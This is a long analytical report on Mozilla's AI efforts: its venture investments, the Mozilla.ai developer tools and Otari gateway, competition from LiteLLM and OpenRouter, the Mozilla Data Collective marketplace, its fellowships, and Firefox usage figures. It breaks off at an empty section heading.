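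The strongest support came from Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, who spent about a decade working on AI at Microsoft, Facebook and Google and left disillusioned. He told Capoot that the big companies contribute to open source while aiming for dominance, and that he was "very confident that they're taking a lot of shortcuts" on safety. He also argued that the few thousand people at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies work in silos, waste tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and are too few to advance AI well enough on their own.

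The remark about shortcuts deserves some weight because Koukoumidis has worked in large laboratories, though he gave no examples and never worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. His claim that the laboratories are too few and too isolated looks weaker now. Closed models pulled further ahead of open ones in the autumn of 2026, so even if secrecy hurts these companies, it has not stopped them from improving quickly. He could still be right about waste, since a rich company can waste resources and still improve quickly.

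Other people who share Mozilla's aims doubt that a fight is wise. Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, said on the February call with Nanabhay, "It can't be competition. We will lose." Knight thinks public-interest groups lack the capital to meet every need themselves and should build relationships with the large technology companies. Surman, who is warier, welcomes those companies' contributions to open source but told Capoot that they will "eat you if you're not careful".

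The founders do meet, which is better evidence of an alliance than anyone's choice of words. In November 2025, 50 founders from 30 portfolio companies, roughly half of the portfolio, spent three days together at Mozilla's festival in Barcelona, and the report that followed contains 16 essays. Mozilla organised the gathering and had invested in everyone there, so it shows that the fund can bring its own companies together, not that a movement has formed by itself.

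### What a small stake can do

A typical seed round sells about a fifth of a company. Musubi, which makes software for moderating online content, raised $5 million in 2025 from Mozilla Ventures and two other firms. In a round like that, $640,000 would buy about 2.6% of the company. In spring 2026 Mozilla joined a $9 million seed round for Era, which makes software for AI gadgets, where the same sum would buy about 1.4%. These stakes would shrink whenever the companies issued new stock to later investors.

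Other firms also tend to set the terms. Abstract Ventures and BoxGroup led Era's round. RPS Ventures led Fiddler's $30 million round in January 2026, and Mozilla was one of at least ten investors, according to Mozilla Ventures' *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C*. That round was almost as large as Mozilla's whole fund. The founders in Barcelona advised others to choose investors carefully, because "misaligned capital can quietly erode your mission". Mozilla may be the investor that shares these companies' missions, but it usually supplies only a small part of their capital.

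The money still matters to a company with five employees and no customers. Mozilla can also introduce founders to each other and to its own engineers. Filament, a portfolio company, worked with Mozilla's Builders programme to extend a Mozilla toolkit so that mobile developers could more easily use code written in the programming language Rust. Germ Network built a private messaging app on a new encryption standard that Mozilla had helped write.

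Pindo is probably the best example of what these ties can produce. Remy Muhire, a former Mozilla fellow who worked on Common Voice, founded it to build communication tools for East Africa. Mozilla had supported his work for years before it bought shares in the company. Pindo and I&M Bank have launched the first voice AI agent for banking in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, which large AI companies had little reason to build first.

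Introductions help less with the obstacle the founders in Barcelona complained about most, which was large companies' fear of choosing a start-up. These companies buy from the biggest cloud providers because nobody gets fired for doing so. To compete, a start-up needs dull but essential features such as single sign-on, access controls and audit logs, and it needs customers willing to be the first to buy. Mozilla could become one of those customers, as it has planned to do with Flower.

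### If a large company buys one of them

A shareholder with 1 or 2% normally cannot stop a sale. Investors in start-ups commonly agree to a drag-along clause, which obliges minority shareholders to sell once a large enough majority accepts an offer. Mozilla would receive its share of the price, and the buyer could make the product closed-source, change its purpose or shut it down. Side letters often lapse when a company is sold. Mozilla does not appear to have announced the sale of a portfolio company to a large technology firm, so outsiders cannot tell how effective its own side letters would be after such a sale.

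As a public benefit corporation, Oumi has somewhat more protection, because its directors owe a duty to its public purpose. But in Delaware, where most American start-ups with venture funding incorporate, only shareholders who together own at least 2% can sue to enforce that duty. If Mozilla invested $640,000 in a $10 million round that sold a fifth of the company, it would own about 1.3%, so under Delaware law it would need another shareholder to sue alongside it.

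Open licences protect the public better than small shareholdings do, at least for code that already exists. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, is a well-known example from outside the portfolio. HashiCorp released it under the Mozilla Public License, which Mozilla wrote, but in August 2023 moved new versions to a licence that stops competitors from selling rival services based on them. HashiCorp held the rights it needed to make that change, but it could not take back what it had already released. Other companies used the last open version to start a free alternative, OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation. IBM later bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion.

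Terraform's users were fortunate that several companies paid developers to continue the work. A smaller project might go out of date after its maker closed it. Oumi's and Transformer Lab's published code would also survive a sale, but somebody would have to maintain it.

Union.ai, another of Mozilla's 2025 investments, has a stronger safeguard. Its business is built on Flyte, an open source program that runs the many steps of an AI or data project in the right order. Flyte belongs to the Linux Foundation, so a company that bought Union.ai would get its staff and commercial products but not ownership of Flyte. Flyte moved there years before Mozilla invested, so Mozilla cannot take credit for the move. But Mozilla could use its side letters to have founders agree to hand their core open source project to an independent foundation once it reaches a certain size. Some founders would refuse, because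 control of the project is part of what a buyer pays for. If founders did agree, the commitment would still apply after Mozilla no longer held shares in the company.

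## Mozilla.ai's tools for developers

Mozilla owns Mozilla.ai, so it needs no side letter with the company. Krikorian blames the success of closed AI on open AI being harder to use, and Mozilla.ai is Mozilla's most direct attempt to fix that. Mozilla.ai's tools let developers change models by editing one line of code, and they restore some of the services people lose when they leave a closed provider. The tools address real problems, but older competitors do much the same job for far more people, and Mozilla.ai has yet to show that it can attract many paying customers.

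### What one call hides

Suppose a shop wants a program that reads each customer's email and labels it as an order, a question or a complaint. With a closed provider, the developer gets a key, which is a password for programs, and sends the email with a few lines of instructions. The provider returns the label almost at once and handles the hosting, safety checks and billing.

To run an open-weight model on its own machines, the shop has to choose a model, find a chip with enough memory, pick a program to run the model and decide what happens when something breaks. Mozilla.ai compared four programs for running models locally and found that settings could change their speed by up to 63%, while the engines underneath performed about equally. It lists the tests on the same blog as *How to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent*.

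Closed providers also attach tools to their models, such as web search and a safe place to run code. A company that moves to an open-weight model usually loses these tools. Mozilla.ai wrote in *Otari*, a May 2026 launch post, "You get a chat endpoint. The rest is yours to rebuild." An endpoint is an address where programs send requests.

### The parts of any-suite

Mozilla.ai first responded with a set of small open source tools, which it calls any-suite or the "Choice-first Stack". Each tool provides a single interface to many rival products that do the same job.

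| Part | What goes in | What comes out | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| any-llm | A request, with the names of a provider and a model | The model's answer in a standard format | Separate code for each provider |
| any-agent | Instructions, a model, tools and the name of an agent framework | A result and a record of every step | Code that works with only one framework |
| any-guardrail | A text and the name of a safety model | A judgement on whether the text is acceptable | Separate code for each safety model |
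| mcpd | A file listing the outside tools an agent may use | One address where the agent can reach them all | Starting and connecting each tool by hand |

Most providers copy OpenAI's API, but with small differences in setting names and response formats. any-llm translates each request into the form the provider expects, then converts the reply into a common format. Many providers publish software for connecting to their models, and any-llm uses it where it exists, so the providers do some of the maintenance. *Introducing any-llm* points out that developers choose a host as well as a model, since several companies may offer the same open model on different terms.

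An agent framework is software for building agents, which use a model to plan and carry out a series of steps. any-agent lets a developer try the same agent in several frameworks and compare the records of each run. It can also pass a record to another model, which evaluates whether the agent did the job properly. This can catch an agent that reached the right answer by a faulty method, but the evaluating model makes mistakes, so people still have to check some of its evaluations.

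any-guardrail covers models that look for dangerous or unwanted text. One common target is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to take control of the model reading it. Changing guardrails becomes easy, but none of them becomes more accurate. Mozilla.ai itself argues that developers should test guardrails as carefully as models, in the language and setting where they will use them.

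Evaluation and memory are the least developed parts of Mozilla.ai's toolset. In January 2026 Mozilla promised that any-suite would combine both with routing, guardrails and agent coordination. Mozilla.ai already had Lumigator, a tool for comparing language models, which it opened to wider use in 2025 (*Building in the Open at Mozilla.ai*, 2025). By May 2026 Lumigator was missing from the company's list of tools, and by October the company had also dropped any-agent from its home page, *We’re building a future where AI works for you*. The closest tool to memory listed there was cq, a shared knowledge store for agents. Mozilla is pursuing portable memory separately, with Mila. The older code remains open for anyone to use, but a developer expecting one coherent kit would find gaps.

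Outside any-suite, Mozilla.ai maintains llamafile, an older Mozilla project that it adopted in 2025, as it explained in *llamafile Returns*. llamafile packs a model and everything needed to run it into one file that works on most computers without installation or an internet connection. A recent version can run a model with 27 billion weights, which the model's makers compressed to 6 gigabytes. llamafile comes closest of Mozilla.ai's offerings to what Krikorian means by ownership, because it requires no account, supplier or payment.

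### Moving a small application to an open model

If the shop built its email program with any-llm, the move from a closed model to an open one looks like this:

```python
# Before: a closed model, reached through OpenAI
completion(provider="openai", model="gpt-4o", messages=messages)

# After: an open model on the shop's own server
completion(provider="ollama", model="mistral-small-4", messages=messages)
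```

The project's own guide, *any-llm*, uses GPT-4o, although the model is old. Ollama is a program for running open models on one's own hardware, and the second model name is the name the shop gave its copy. The developer may also have to supply the server's address. The rest of the program can stay the same because the answer arrives in the same format.

This saves some tedious work, but changing that line is the easiest part of the move. The shop wrote its instructions for GPT-4o, and another model may follow them less well. To find out, the developer could run 500 emails that staff have already labelled through both models and count the mistakes. If the closed model got 96% right and the open one 93%, the open model would make 300 more mistakes a day at 10,000 emails a day. Correcting them at a minute each would take five hours a day, which would cancel out almost any saving on the model.

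The shop also needs hardware. Mistral Small 4, released in March 2026, has 119 billion weights but uses only about 6 billion for each token, which makes it fast for its size. *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (Willison, 2026) lists the download as 242 gigabytes. That is too large for the memory of a single Nvidia B200, a powerful AI chip, but the model should fit if the shop stores each weight in one byte instead of two. In August a B200 cost about $6 an hour to rent or $45,000 to buy, according to the education technology writer Stephen Downes. Mistral also hosts the model and charges $0.15 per million input tokens, according to Vucense.

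This example assumes that each email and its instructions total 2,000 tokens. The answer is one word, so output costs almost nothing. The shop uses 600 million tokens in a 30-day month. Closed models vary widely in price, so the table shows two illustrative rates.

| How the shop runs the model | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Closed model at $5 per million input tokens | $3,000 |
| Closed model at $1 per million input tokens | $600 |
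| Mistral Small 4, hosted by Mistral | $90 |
| Mistral Small 4 on a B200 rented all day | $4,320 |
| Mistral Small 4 on a B200 rented one hour a day | $180 |

The open model is by far the cheapest option when another company hosts it, but the most expensive when the shop rents a chip day and night. The rented chip would cost less than Mistral's service only above about 480,000 emails a day, and it would then have to read 11,000 tokens per second continuously. Renting the chip for an hour each evening is a good compromise if customers can wait and the chip can process the day's email in that time.

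A smaller model might do the job on a cheaper chip. Willison noted Alibaba's claim that its Qwen3.6-27B is better at coding than one of the company's earlier models, which has 397 billion weights, and sorting email is much easier than coding. But someone at the shop would still have to install security updates, test new models and respond when the server fails. Even a day or two of an engineer's time each month could cost more than the cheaper closed model.

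For a business this small, "owners, not renters" is therefore poor financial advice if it means buying or renting chips. Self-hosting makes more sense for companies that have heavy, steady traffic or data they can't send to anyone else. The shop can still benefit from any-llm, which lets it switch just as easily to a cheaper host of an open model.

### From a library to a gateway

Otari does some of the work that any-llm leaves to the developer. any-llm is a library that runs inside one application, whereas Otari is a gateway, a server between all of a company's applications and the models they use. Each application sends its requests to Otari with a key that Otari issued. Otari checks the key and the user's budget, adds the provider's real key, forwards the request and records the cost. The project's guide, *otari*, shows that programs written for OpenAI's API need little more than a new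 address and key to use Otari.

Otari can also give an open-weight model tools it would otherwise lack. If the model requests a web search to find today's exchange rate, Otari performs the search and returns the results. If the model requests code execution, Otari runs the code in an isolated container where it can't damage anything else. This works with any model that can request tools. Otari comes closer than any-llm to Krikorian's goal of a single call because it supplies part of what a closed provider bundles with its model.

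Mozilla.ai earns money from Otari.ai, the version it hosts. Customers put money in a wallet and pay by the token for closed or open-weight models, and by November 2026 they could also buy subscriptions for open-weight models. Companies can instead run the open source version on their own servers, which keeps their prompts and logs away from Mozilla.ai. Customers of the hosted service again depend on an outside provider, but they can keep using its software if they leave.

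The gateway, Otari, is a slightly awkward product for Mozilla.ai because it is a proxy, a program that relays requests, and the any-llm guide lists the need for "a hosted proxy" among the limitations of OpenRouter and another service, Portkey. Mozilla.ai can fairly reply that users can host Otari themselves, but they can also do that with the most popular competitor.

### LiteLLM and OpenRouter

That competitor is LiteLLM, an open source library and gateway from the San Francisco start-up BerriAI. It connects to more than 100 model APIs, tracks costs and balances traffic, and companies can run it themselves. In 2026 it had about 59,000 GitHub stars and 1,700 contributors, according to beam's *BerriAI/litellm*. Beam's *mozilla-ai/any-llm* lists 2,200 stars and 68 contributors for any-llm. Otari had 267 stars in July, three months after Mozilla.ai created the project, according to SourcePulse's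 *otari*.

LiteLLM had a long head start on any-llm. Mozilla.ai introduced any-llm on 24 July 2025 and released version 1.0 on 4 November, according to Briefly's *Mozilla.ai releases universal interface to LLMs*. Mozilla.ai has since added a version for the Go programming language, and LangChain, a popular framework for AI applications, lists any-llm among its integrations. But the main production use Mozilla.ai cites for any-llm is in its own products, and at least two of the case studies on its blog are about its own staff. It does not appear to have named an outside company that relies on any-llm or Otari.

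Mozilla.ai argues that any-llm is more reliable because it uses the providers' own software, while LiteLLM writes its own code to connect to them. The design is sensible, but it makes any-llm depend on more outside packages, each of which could break or carry malicious code.

LiteLLM suffered such an attack in March 2026, when someone published versions containing malicious code. People and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours they were available, according to PyPI (2026), the main site for sharing Python software. This gave Mozilla.ai a good opportunity to win over worried users, and its guide says they can switch from LiteLLM by changing only the import and model name. Yet LiteLLM kept its lead. At the time of the attack, it usually had 15 to 20 million installations a week, according to PyPI. In November, pepy.tech's *litellm* counted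 97 million downloads in 30 days, or more than 22 million a week. Some of these come from automated tests, and the two sites may count differently, but there is no sign that users left in large numbers.

OpenRouter has been more successful commercially. It offers more than 400 models from over 80 providers through one hosted service, and Sacra estimated that by August 2026 it was earning at a rate of $160 million a year. That month the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it. Fortune (2026) reported a price of more than $7 billion, about five times Mozilla's reserves. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* explains that OpenRouter is appealing because whoever routes the requests can influence which providers get the work.

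Mozilla was therefore right that this layer would become important, but others were already strong in it, including Vercel, a web hosting company with its own gateway. Open source software also brings in much less money here than a hosted service does. LiteLLM was earning about $7 million a year in August, according to a report carried by the jobs site Simplify. It had raised $1.6 million in seed funding, about a twentieth of what Mozilla gave Mozilla.ai. To help meet Mozilla's 2028 target of three organisations that each earn more than $25 million, Mozilla.ai will have to earn several times as much as LiteLLM, which has about 27 times as many stars as any-llm.

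### Does easy switching help closed models too?

A tool that makes it easy to change models also makes closed models easier to use. In *Show HN*, the post that launched any-llm on the forum Hacker News, AMeckes, one of the tool's makers, showed how simple switching was by moving from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one. A developer who did this would still be using a model from one of Mozilla's two named opponents. Otari.ai goes further by selling access to closed models, so Mozilla.ai has a financial interest in customers using them.

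Mozilla.ai gave its fullest answer in *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, from August 2026, which argues that "models are transient; systems are permanent". It says companies will replace their models many times, so they should own the lasting parts of their systems, including the rules for choosing a model, the tests and the plans for when a provider fails. It also warns that a company hosting those rules could change owners overnight, as OpenRouter's customers had just seen. Krikorian had made a similar case to Hendrix in June, saying the central question was whether people own or rent their AI, not whether it is open or closed.

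This addresses lock-in well, because a customer who can leave within minutes has some bargaining power, even over a closed provider. Developers could already use closed models with a single call before any-llm existed, so Mozilla.ai has not made them much easier to adopt. The larger benefit probably goes to models that developers would otherwise not have bothered to try, many of which are open.

But owning the gateway does little to reduce the power of OpenAI and Anthropic if most requests still go to them. They would keep the revenue, and they could still raise prices or withdraw a model that customers had no tested replacement for. Mozilla.ai could provide better evidence by publishing the share of tokens on Otari.ai that goes to open-weight models. OpenRouter already publishes similar figures. If the share were high or rising, the objection would be much weaker.

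### From laboratory to business

Mozilla gave Mozilla.ai $30 million at its launch in 2023. Moez Draief, who announced the company with Surman, was still its managing director in 2024, according to the Mozilla Foundation. In March 2025 John Dickerson took over as chief executive. He had been a computer science professor at the University of Maryland and had co-founded Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems. Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that Mozilla.ai had begun as "more of a pure R&D lab" and that his job was to make it a business with revenue and outside investors (*Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability*, 2025).

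Mozilla.ai's first commercial product was a platform for office workers, released in an early version in October 2025. Users describe a repetitive task in ordinary language and an agent carries it out. Octonous, which opened to the public as a test version in 2026, appears to be its successor. Dickerson had said that the platform would use Mozilla.ai's open source parts but would not itself be open source. This is a common way to fund open source work, but it means customers rent the product rather than own it. Mozilla.ai then added Clawbolt, an assistant that helps tradespeople with invoices and schedules. In May 2026 Octonous, Clawbolt and Otari were all free test versions, although customers could already pay for models through Otari.ai.

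Otari has since become Mozilla.ai's main product. The company launched it as a gateway in May, called it a "control plane" in July in *Introducing Otari*, and by October was calling it an "operating system for AI governance". Another July post, *The Control Layer*, describes how a feature that costs $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 once many people use it, and names hospitals, banks and public agencies among the organisations that most need such a tool. These organisations have good reasons to want spending limits and software on their own servers, but they are also the kind of cautious buyers that the founders in Mozilla's venture portfolio found hard to win.

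These changes give the developers Krikorian was addressing in January reason for some caution. People build on a library only if they expect somebody to maintain it for years, and any-agent went from being one of Mozilla.ai's main tools to being absent from its home page in about nine months. The changes are not alarming in themselves, since start-ups often try several products before one sells.

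The company's leadership is also unclear. In August 2026 AI Engineer's *Mozilla.ai* still named Dickerson as chief executive. By early December the leadership page on Mozilla's website listed only Sally Coome as chief of staff, Alejandro Gonzalez as vice-president of engineering, and Krikorian and Surman as directors. Mozilla does not appear to have announced that Dickerson left, so the page may be incomplete. Mozilla.ai does not appear to have announced the investment round that Dickerson planned for early 2026, but Mozilla said in its annual report that it would invest more in the company this year.

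## The Mozilla Data Collective

Developers can use Mozilla.ai's tools to switch between models, but they need data to train a model or adapt one to a language it handles badly. Mozilla hopes they will get it from the Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace where communities, institutions and companies publish datasets on terms they set, which can include a price. The Collective gives data owners more say over how their data is used than they usually get, and it offers data in languages that commercial suppliers mostly ignore. But it is far too small to weaken OpenAI or Anthropic, and it has not yet shown how much money it has earned for anyone.

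### From Common Voice to a marketplace

The Collective grew out of Common Voice, whose volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings. By November 2025 they had recorded more than 30,000 hours of speech in about 300 languages, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025). Developers have used the recordings to detect faked voices, translate between patients and doctors, and build a chatbot that explains land rights to women in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Mozilla's announcement gives two different figures for the number of volunteers, "over 1 million" and 750,000.

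For years Mozilla let anyone download Common Voice and use it for any purpose. Generative AI made some volunteers less comfortable with this, and communities that had gladly given their speech began asking who benefited when large AI companies used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026). Some still wanted to give everything away, while others wanted to be paid or to know what a company planned to do with their data. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who used to run Common Voice, told Cullen (2026) in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* that some would trade their data for free use of the resulting model.

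Lewis-Jong founded the Collective so that each group could choose. An early version opened in September 2025, and the official launch followed that November. In May 2026 the Collective became a separate British company. By then the Mozilla Foundation (2026) had committed up to $10 million to it and paid out half. Mozilla applies its double bottom line to the Collective too. Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE, "If we don't hit our mission stage gates, we don't get to exist."

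The collection has grown quickly. The April figure below comes from *Mozilla Data Collective*, an entry in an outside catalogue, and the other figures come from the Foundation.

| Date | Datasets | Languages | Organisations sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 300+ | 286 | – |
| April 2026 | 470+ | – | – |
| May 2026 | 600+ | 300+ | 190+ |

Common Voice has a separate dataset for each language, so it probably accounted for most of the 300 at launch. If so, much of the growth since then came from other organisations. They have added Hazaragi literature from Afghanistan, oral histories in the Mada language of Cameroon, and Swiss newspapers in Romansh.

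### One dataset, from uploader to user

On the Mozilla Data Collective, the Institute of African Digital Humanities lists recordings of Bamun, a language of Cameroon, matched with text so that developers can build a synthetic voice. Suppose a similar institute has recorded 50 hours of Bamun conversation and wants to give the recordings to universities for free but charge companies $2,000.

The institute first registers, and the Collective reviews the organisation and the dataset. It rejects copyrighted material if the uploader lacks the rights, and does not accept "fair use" as a justification. The institute must also promise that it treated the speakers fairly and obtained any consent the law requires. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025), the institute needs written permission to upload personal data, health records or anything that could reasonably be used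 to identify people biometrically. Read literally, the biometric rule would cover most voice recordings, so the Collective presumably grants many exceptions.

Next, the institute fills in a datasheet describing the recordings and their intended uses, and either picks a standard open licence or writes its own. It can ask for credit or payment, allow only research or education, or limit use to certain countries or kinds of organisation. The licence is a contract between the institute and each user, and the Collective is not a party to it.

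The institute keeps ownership of the recordings but by default gives the Collective the exclusive right to host them. That default is strange for a project whose parent campaigns against lock-in. The institute can opt out of exclusivity when it uploads, though the Collective may then apply different commercial terms.

A company that wants the recordings has to open an account and accept the licence. In May 2026 the Collective added a feature that lets the institute ask applicants about their plans and approve them before any download. Paid licences followed on 30 July, according to Pangeanic (2026), one of the first sellers. The company would pay $2,100. The institute would get its full $2,000, and the Collective would keep the other $100, a 5% charge that it reinvests in the platform, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025).

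Mozilla often says that contributors keep 100% of the fee, but the money goes to whoever uploads the dataset. The people whose speech was recorded get a share only if the uploader gives them one. The first sellers included Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in rural areas to produce data, and established data businesses such as TAUS and Pangeanic. At the launch in November 2025, Mozilla had promised "No middle-actors, vendors, or brokers involved," but a company that collects speech from freelancers and sells it through the Collective seems to be a vendor.

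The Collective does not appear to have published its sales or its payments to uploaders. In May it reported that "thousands" of laboratories, journalists, researchers and companies were using its datasets, but nobody could yet buy one through the platform. Its low charge is good for data owners, but it would have to sell $20 million of licences a year to earn $1 million. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that "not being greedy" is a competitive advantage. It may well attract uploaders, but the Collective could need the Foundation's money for a long time.

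### When someone breaks the terms

Suppose the company now passes the Bamun recordings to another firm. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid users to try to identify the people in a dataset, or to republish it unless its licence allows this. The Collective can close the company's account and require it to delete its copies. Mozilla also lists watermarks and tags specific to each user as safeguards, which could reveal whose copy leaked. Lewis-Jong described further protections to Cullen, including take-down procedures, lawyers in several countries and users who report misuse, but admitted that none of this rules out bad actors.

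The institute would have to enforce the licence itself. Under the provider terms, the Collective may monitor users but is not required to, and the institute can seek compensation only from the company that broke the licence. Few institutes in Cameroon would sue a foreign company over $2,000. These terms date from before the Collective became a separate company and began selling licences, so it may have improved them since.

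AI makes breaches harder to find. A tag can identify a leaked file, but a trained model doesn't contain its training files in a form anyone can inspect, and outsiders usually can't prove what a closed model learned from. Deleting the recordings doesn't change a model already trained on them. Conditions such as "research only" therefore mostly restrain companies that already care about the law. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation and the French research agency CNRS, is trying to make such limits enforceable through licences, technical standards and lawsuits.

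### Does licensed data weaken the largest laboratories?

Lewis-Jong argues that AI companies are reaching the limits of web data. Ten languages account for about 80% of the web's content, and scraping is becoming legally riskier. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Much of the data AI companies lack belongs to archives and communities that will share it only with people they trust. If these owners can set terms and bargain together, smaller developers gain a legal supply of data that they could not have negotiated alone, while the largest laboratories lose a free one.

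The argument depends partly on whether AI companies need licences at all, and courts disagree. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a Creative Commons presentation (Hollich, 2026), contrasts *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which an American court found that training was fair use, with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which another found that it was not. A German court ruled against OpenAI for storing and reproducing song lyrics. Where training without permission is legal, a company has little reason to pay for data it can find online, so the Collective has the most bargaining power over data that was never on the web.

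If courts required licences, the richest companies could most easily afford them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* authors' claims over pirated copies of their books, which is more than Mozilla's entire reserves. A small open source developer could not pay anything like that, so a strict licensing rule could strengthen the companies Mozilla wants to challenge. The Collective's best answer is that owners can vary their terms, so the owners of the Bamun recordings could charge OpenAI a great deal and let a university use them for free.

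Training a frontier model also takes far more data than the Collective has, so a laboratory that lost access to all of it would lose little. All of Common Voice comes to roughly 270 million words, or about 360 million tokens, at about 9,000 words an hour. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on around 15 trillion tokens in 2024, more than 40,000 times as many. The gap is smaller for speech, but OpenAI trained the first version of its Whisper speech recognition model on 680,000 hours of audio, about 23 times as much as Common Voice has.

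Mozilla's Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that the Collective aims to connect developers with communities the market has overlooked, not necessarily to compete directly with the large data brokers. This is a much stronger case, because Whisper's 680,000 hours covered 97 languages, most of them thinly, while Common Voice covers about three times as many. Common Voice averages only 100 hours per language, but adapting an existing model to a new language takes far less data than training one from scratch. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that founders keep describing products that work brilliantly as long as you speak English "like you're from Surrey". Local developers can serve other speakers first, as Pindo did in Rwanda.

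OpenAI could license the same recordings, which would make ChatGPT better at Bamun. This might be good for Bamun speakers, especially if they were paid, but it would not weaken OpenAI. In Mozilla's launch announcement, Emmanuel Ngué Um, a Basaa speaker at the University of Yaoundé I, welcomed AI's benefits for African languages and asked for "fair collaboration" between data providers and those who build services. A good contract with a large AI lab could satisfy that request. The Collective is therefore better suited to making AI fairer to data owners than to making the industry less concentrated.

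### The cost to openness

Since October 2025, developers have had to create an account with the Collective and accept its terms to download Common Voice, according to a notice the Mozilla Foundation posted on Hugging Face. These requirements are small, but they apply to what had been one of the best-known open datasets in AI.

Restrictive licences cause bigger problems. A developer who trains a model on research-only recordings can't safely release it for commercial use. A developer also can't publish the training data along with the model, as Oumi recommends, if the licence forbids copying. Creative Commons advises people to choose the most permissive licence that meets their goals, because stricter ones get in the way of human users "while doing little to prevent AI usage", as Hollich puts it. Open developers may suffer most, because they disclose what they trained on, which makes them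 the easiest to catch if they breach a licence.

Mozilla can answer that uploaders can still choose an open licence, and that some communities would share nothing if openness were the only option, so a restricted Bamun dataset is better than none. This argument is convincing for new data, but less so for Common Voice, which volunteers had already recorded and Mozilla had released without these hurdles.

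### Grants, fellowships and the incubator

The Foundation also pays people outside Mozilla to build public-interest technology. In its June 2025 strategy, Mozilla wanted the Foundation to make more technical grants and to use the Collective to become a steward of public AI infrastructure. Its main programmes for 2026 were fairly small:

| Programme | Recipients | Amount for each |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla Fellows, hosted by another organisation | Up to 10 fellows across both tracks | $100,000 |
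| Mozilla Fellows, working independently | Included in the 10 above | $125,000 |
| Democracy x AI incubator | 10 projects | $50,000 |
| Democracy x AI incubator, second stage | 2 of the 10 projects | A further $250,000 |

The incubator helps teams with a working prototype find users and lasting funding. Mozilla Foundation's *Good tech needs more runway* (2025) announced the first four teams, including an Argentine group whose tool lets people without technical training look for bias in language models. The second cohort is working on AI and democracy and will share $1 million. It drew 1,073 applications from 114 countries, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, and fewer than one in a hundred succeeded.

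The fellowships support individuals, and one of their themes is community-owned datasets. Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* lists seven host organisations. One of them, Instituto Fogo Cruzado in Brazil, wanted a fellow to help extend its tracking of police violence from 4 state capitals to 27. Fellows own what they make but agree to release their code under open licences. If each host took one fellow and three others worked independently, the programme would cost $1.075 million. Mozilla might pay little of that itself, because the Ford Foundation approved $3 million for the fellowships over three years, according to its *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program*.

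The fellowships and the democracy incubator total about $2 million, close to the $2.2 million Mozilla gave in grants in 2024 and less than 2% of its planned AI spending for 2026. In January, Mozilla also promised a residency for artists and other creative people in *Where we're going, together*, but didn't give a budget. The Foundation could probably fund several times as many democracy projects and still find good ones, judging by the number of applications. Thirty more at $50,000 each would cost $1.5 million.

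## AI in Firefox and Thunderbird

Mozilla's fellowships and incubator support about 20 people and teams a year, while Firefox reaches about 200 million people a month. Firefox, Thunderbird and the other core products account for about four fifths of Mozilla's budget. In its annual report, Mozilla called growing Firefox "our biggest priority".

Firefox gives Mozilla influence that it lacks elsewhere in AI. Few people will ever set up a gateway or download a model's weights, but many will try an assistant in a browser they already have open. Google has built Gemini into Chrome and Microsoft has built Copilot into Edge, so browser makers increasingly decide which AI people see first. Mozilla offers models from several companies, including some it opposes, and lets people turn all of them off. This is a reasonable use of its position, but Mozilla's own assistant is still a test version that most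 Firefox users can't get.

### How many people use Firefox

Mansfeld and Inden (2026) used the figure of 200 million in *A Browser's Perspective*, a July talk about Firefox's network data, and Mozilla repeated it in October. The public count behind the figure now combines computers and phones, according to Mozilla (2026), and has stayed close to 200 million since 2021.

In its strategy paper, Mozilla (2025) gave a figure of 145 million Firefox users. This most likely counts only people on computers, which would leave about 55 million on phones. Older figures fit this reading. Firefox had about 244 million monthly users on computers at the end of 2018 and 198 million in the second quarter of 2021, according to PC Gamer's *Firefox has lost 46M users over the last three years*. A fall to 145 million by mid-2025 would continue the trend, with Firefox losing about 40% of its desktop users in six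 and a half years.

The flat line since 2021 is harder to explain. If 198 million people used Firefox on computers that year, adding phone users should have put the total well above 200 million. Mozilla may have changed how it counts, or its chart may be too coarse to show a gradual fall. Either way, the total can stay flat while use falls on computers, where Mozilla has put most of its AI features.

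Outside measures also show Firefox use falling, but they differ on how fast. TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap* (2026) cites Statcounter, which measures visits to websites that carry its tracking code. TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* uses data from Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the web's traffic.

| Measure of Firefox's share | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
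| Statcounter, computers (May) | 5.88% | 3.79% |
| Cloudflare, computers (third quarter) | 8.04% | 7.40% |
| Cloudflare, phones (third quarter) | 0.58% | 0.66% |

Firefox lost more than a third of its desktop share in a year according to Statcounter's figures, but only 8% according to Cloudflare's. Mozilla employees replied that Statcounter may miss Firefox users, because people who block trackers also block its code. PiunikaWeb (2026) objected that other browsers have ad blockers too. Cloudflare's measure is probably better here, because it counts requests passing through its own network, which blockers can't hide. Firefox therefore seems to be losing share slowly on computers and gaining a little on phones, from a very low base.

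### The revolt and the off switch

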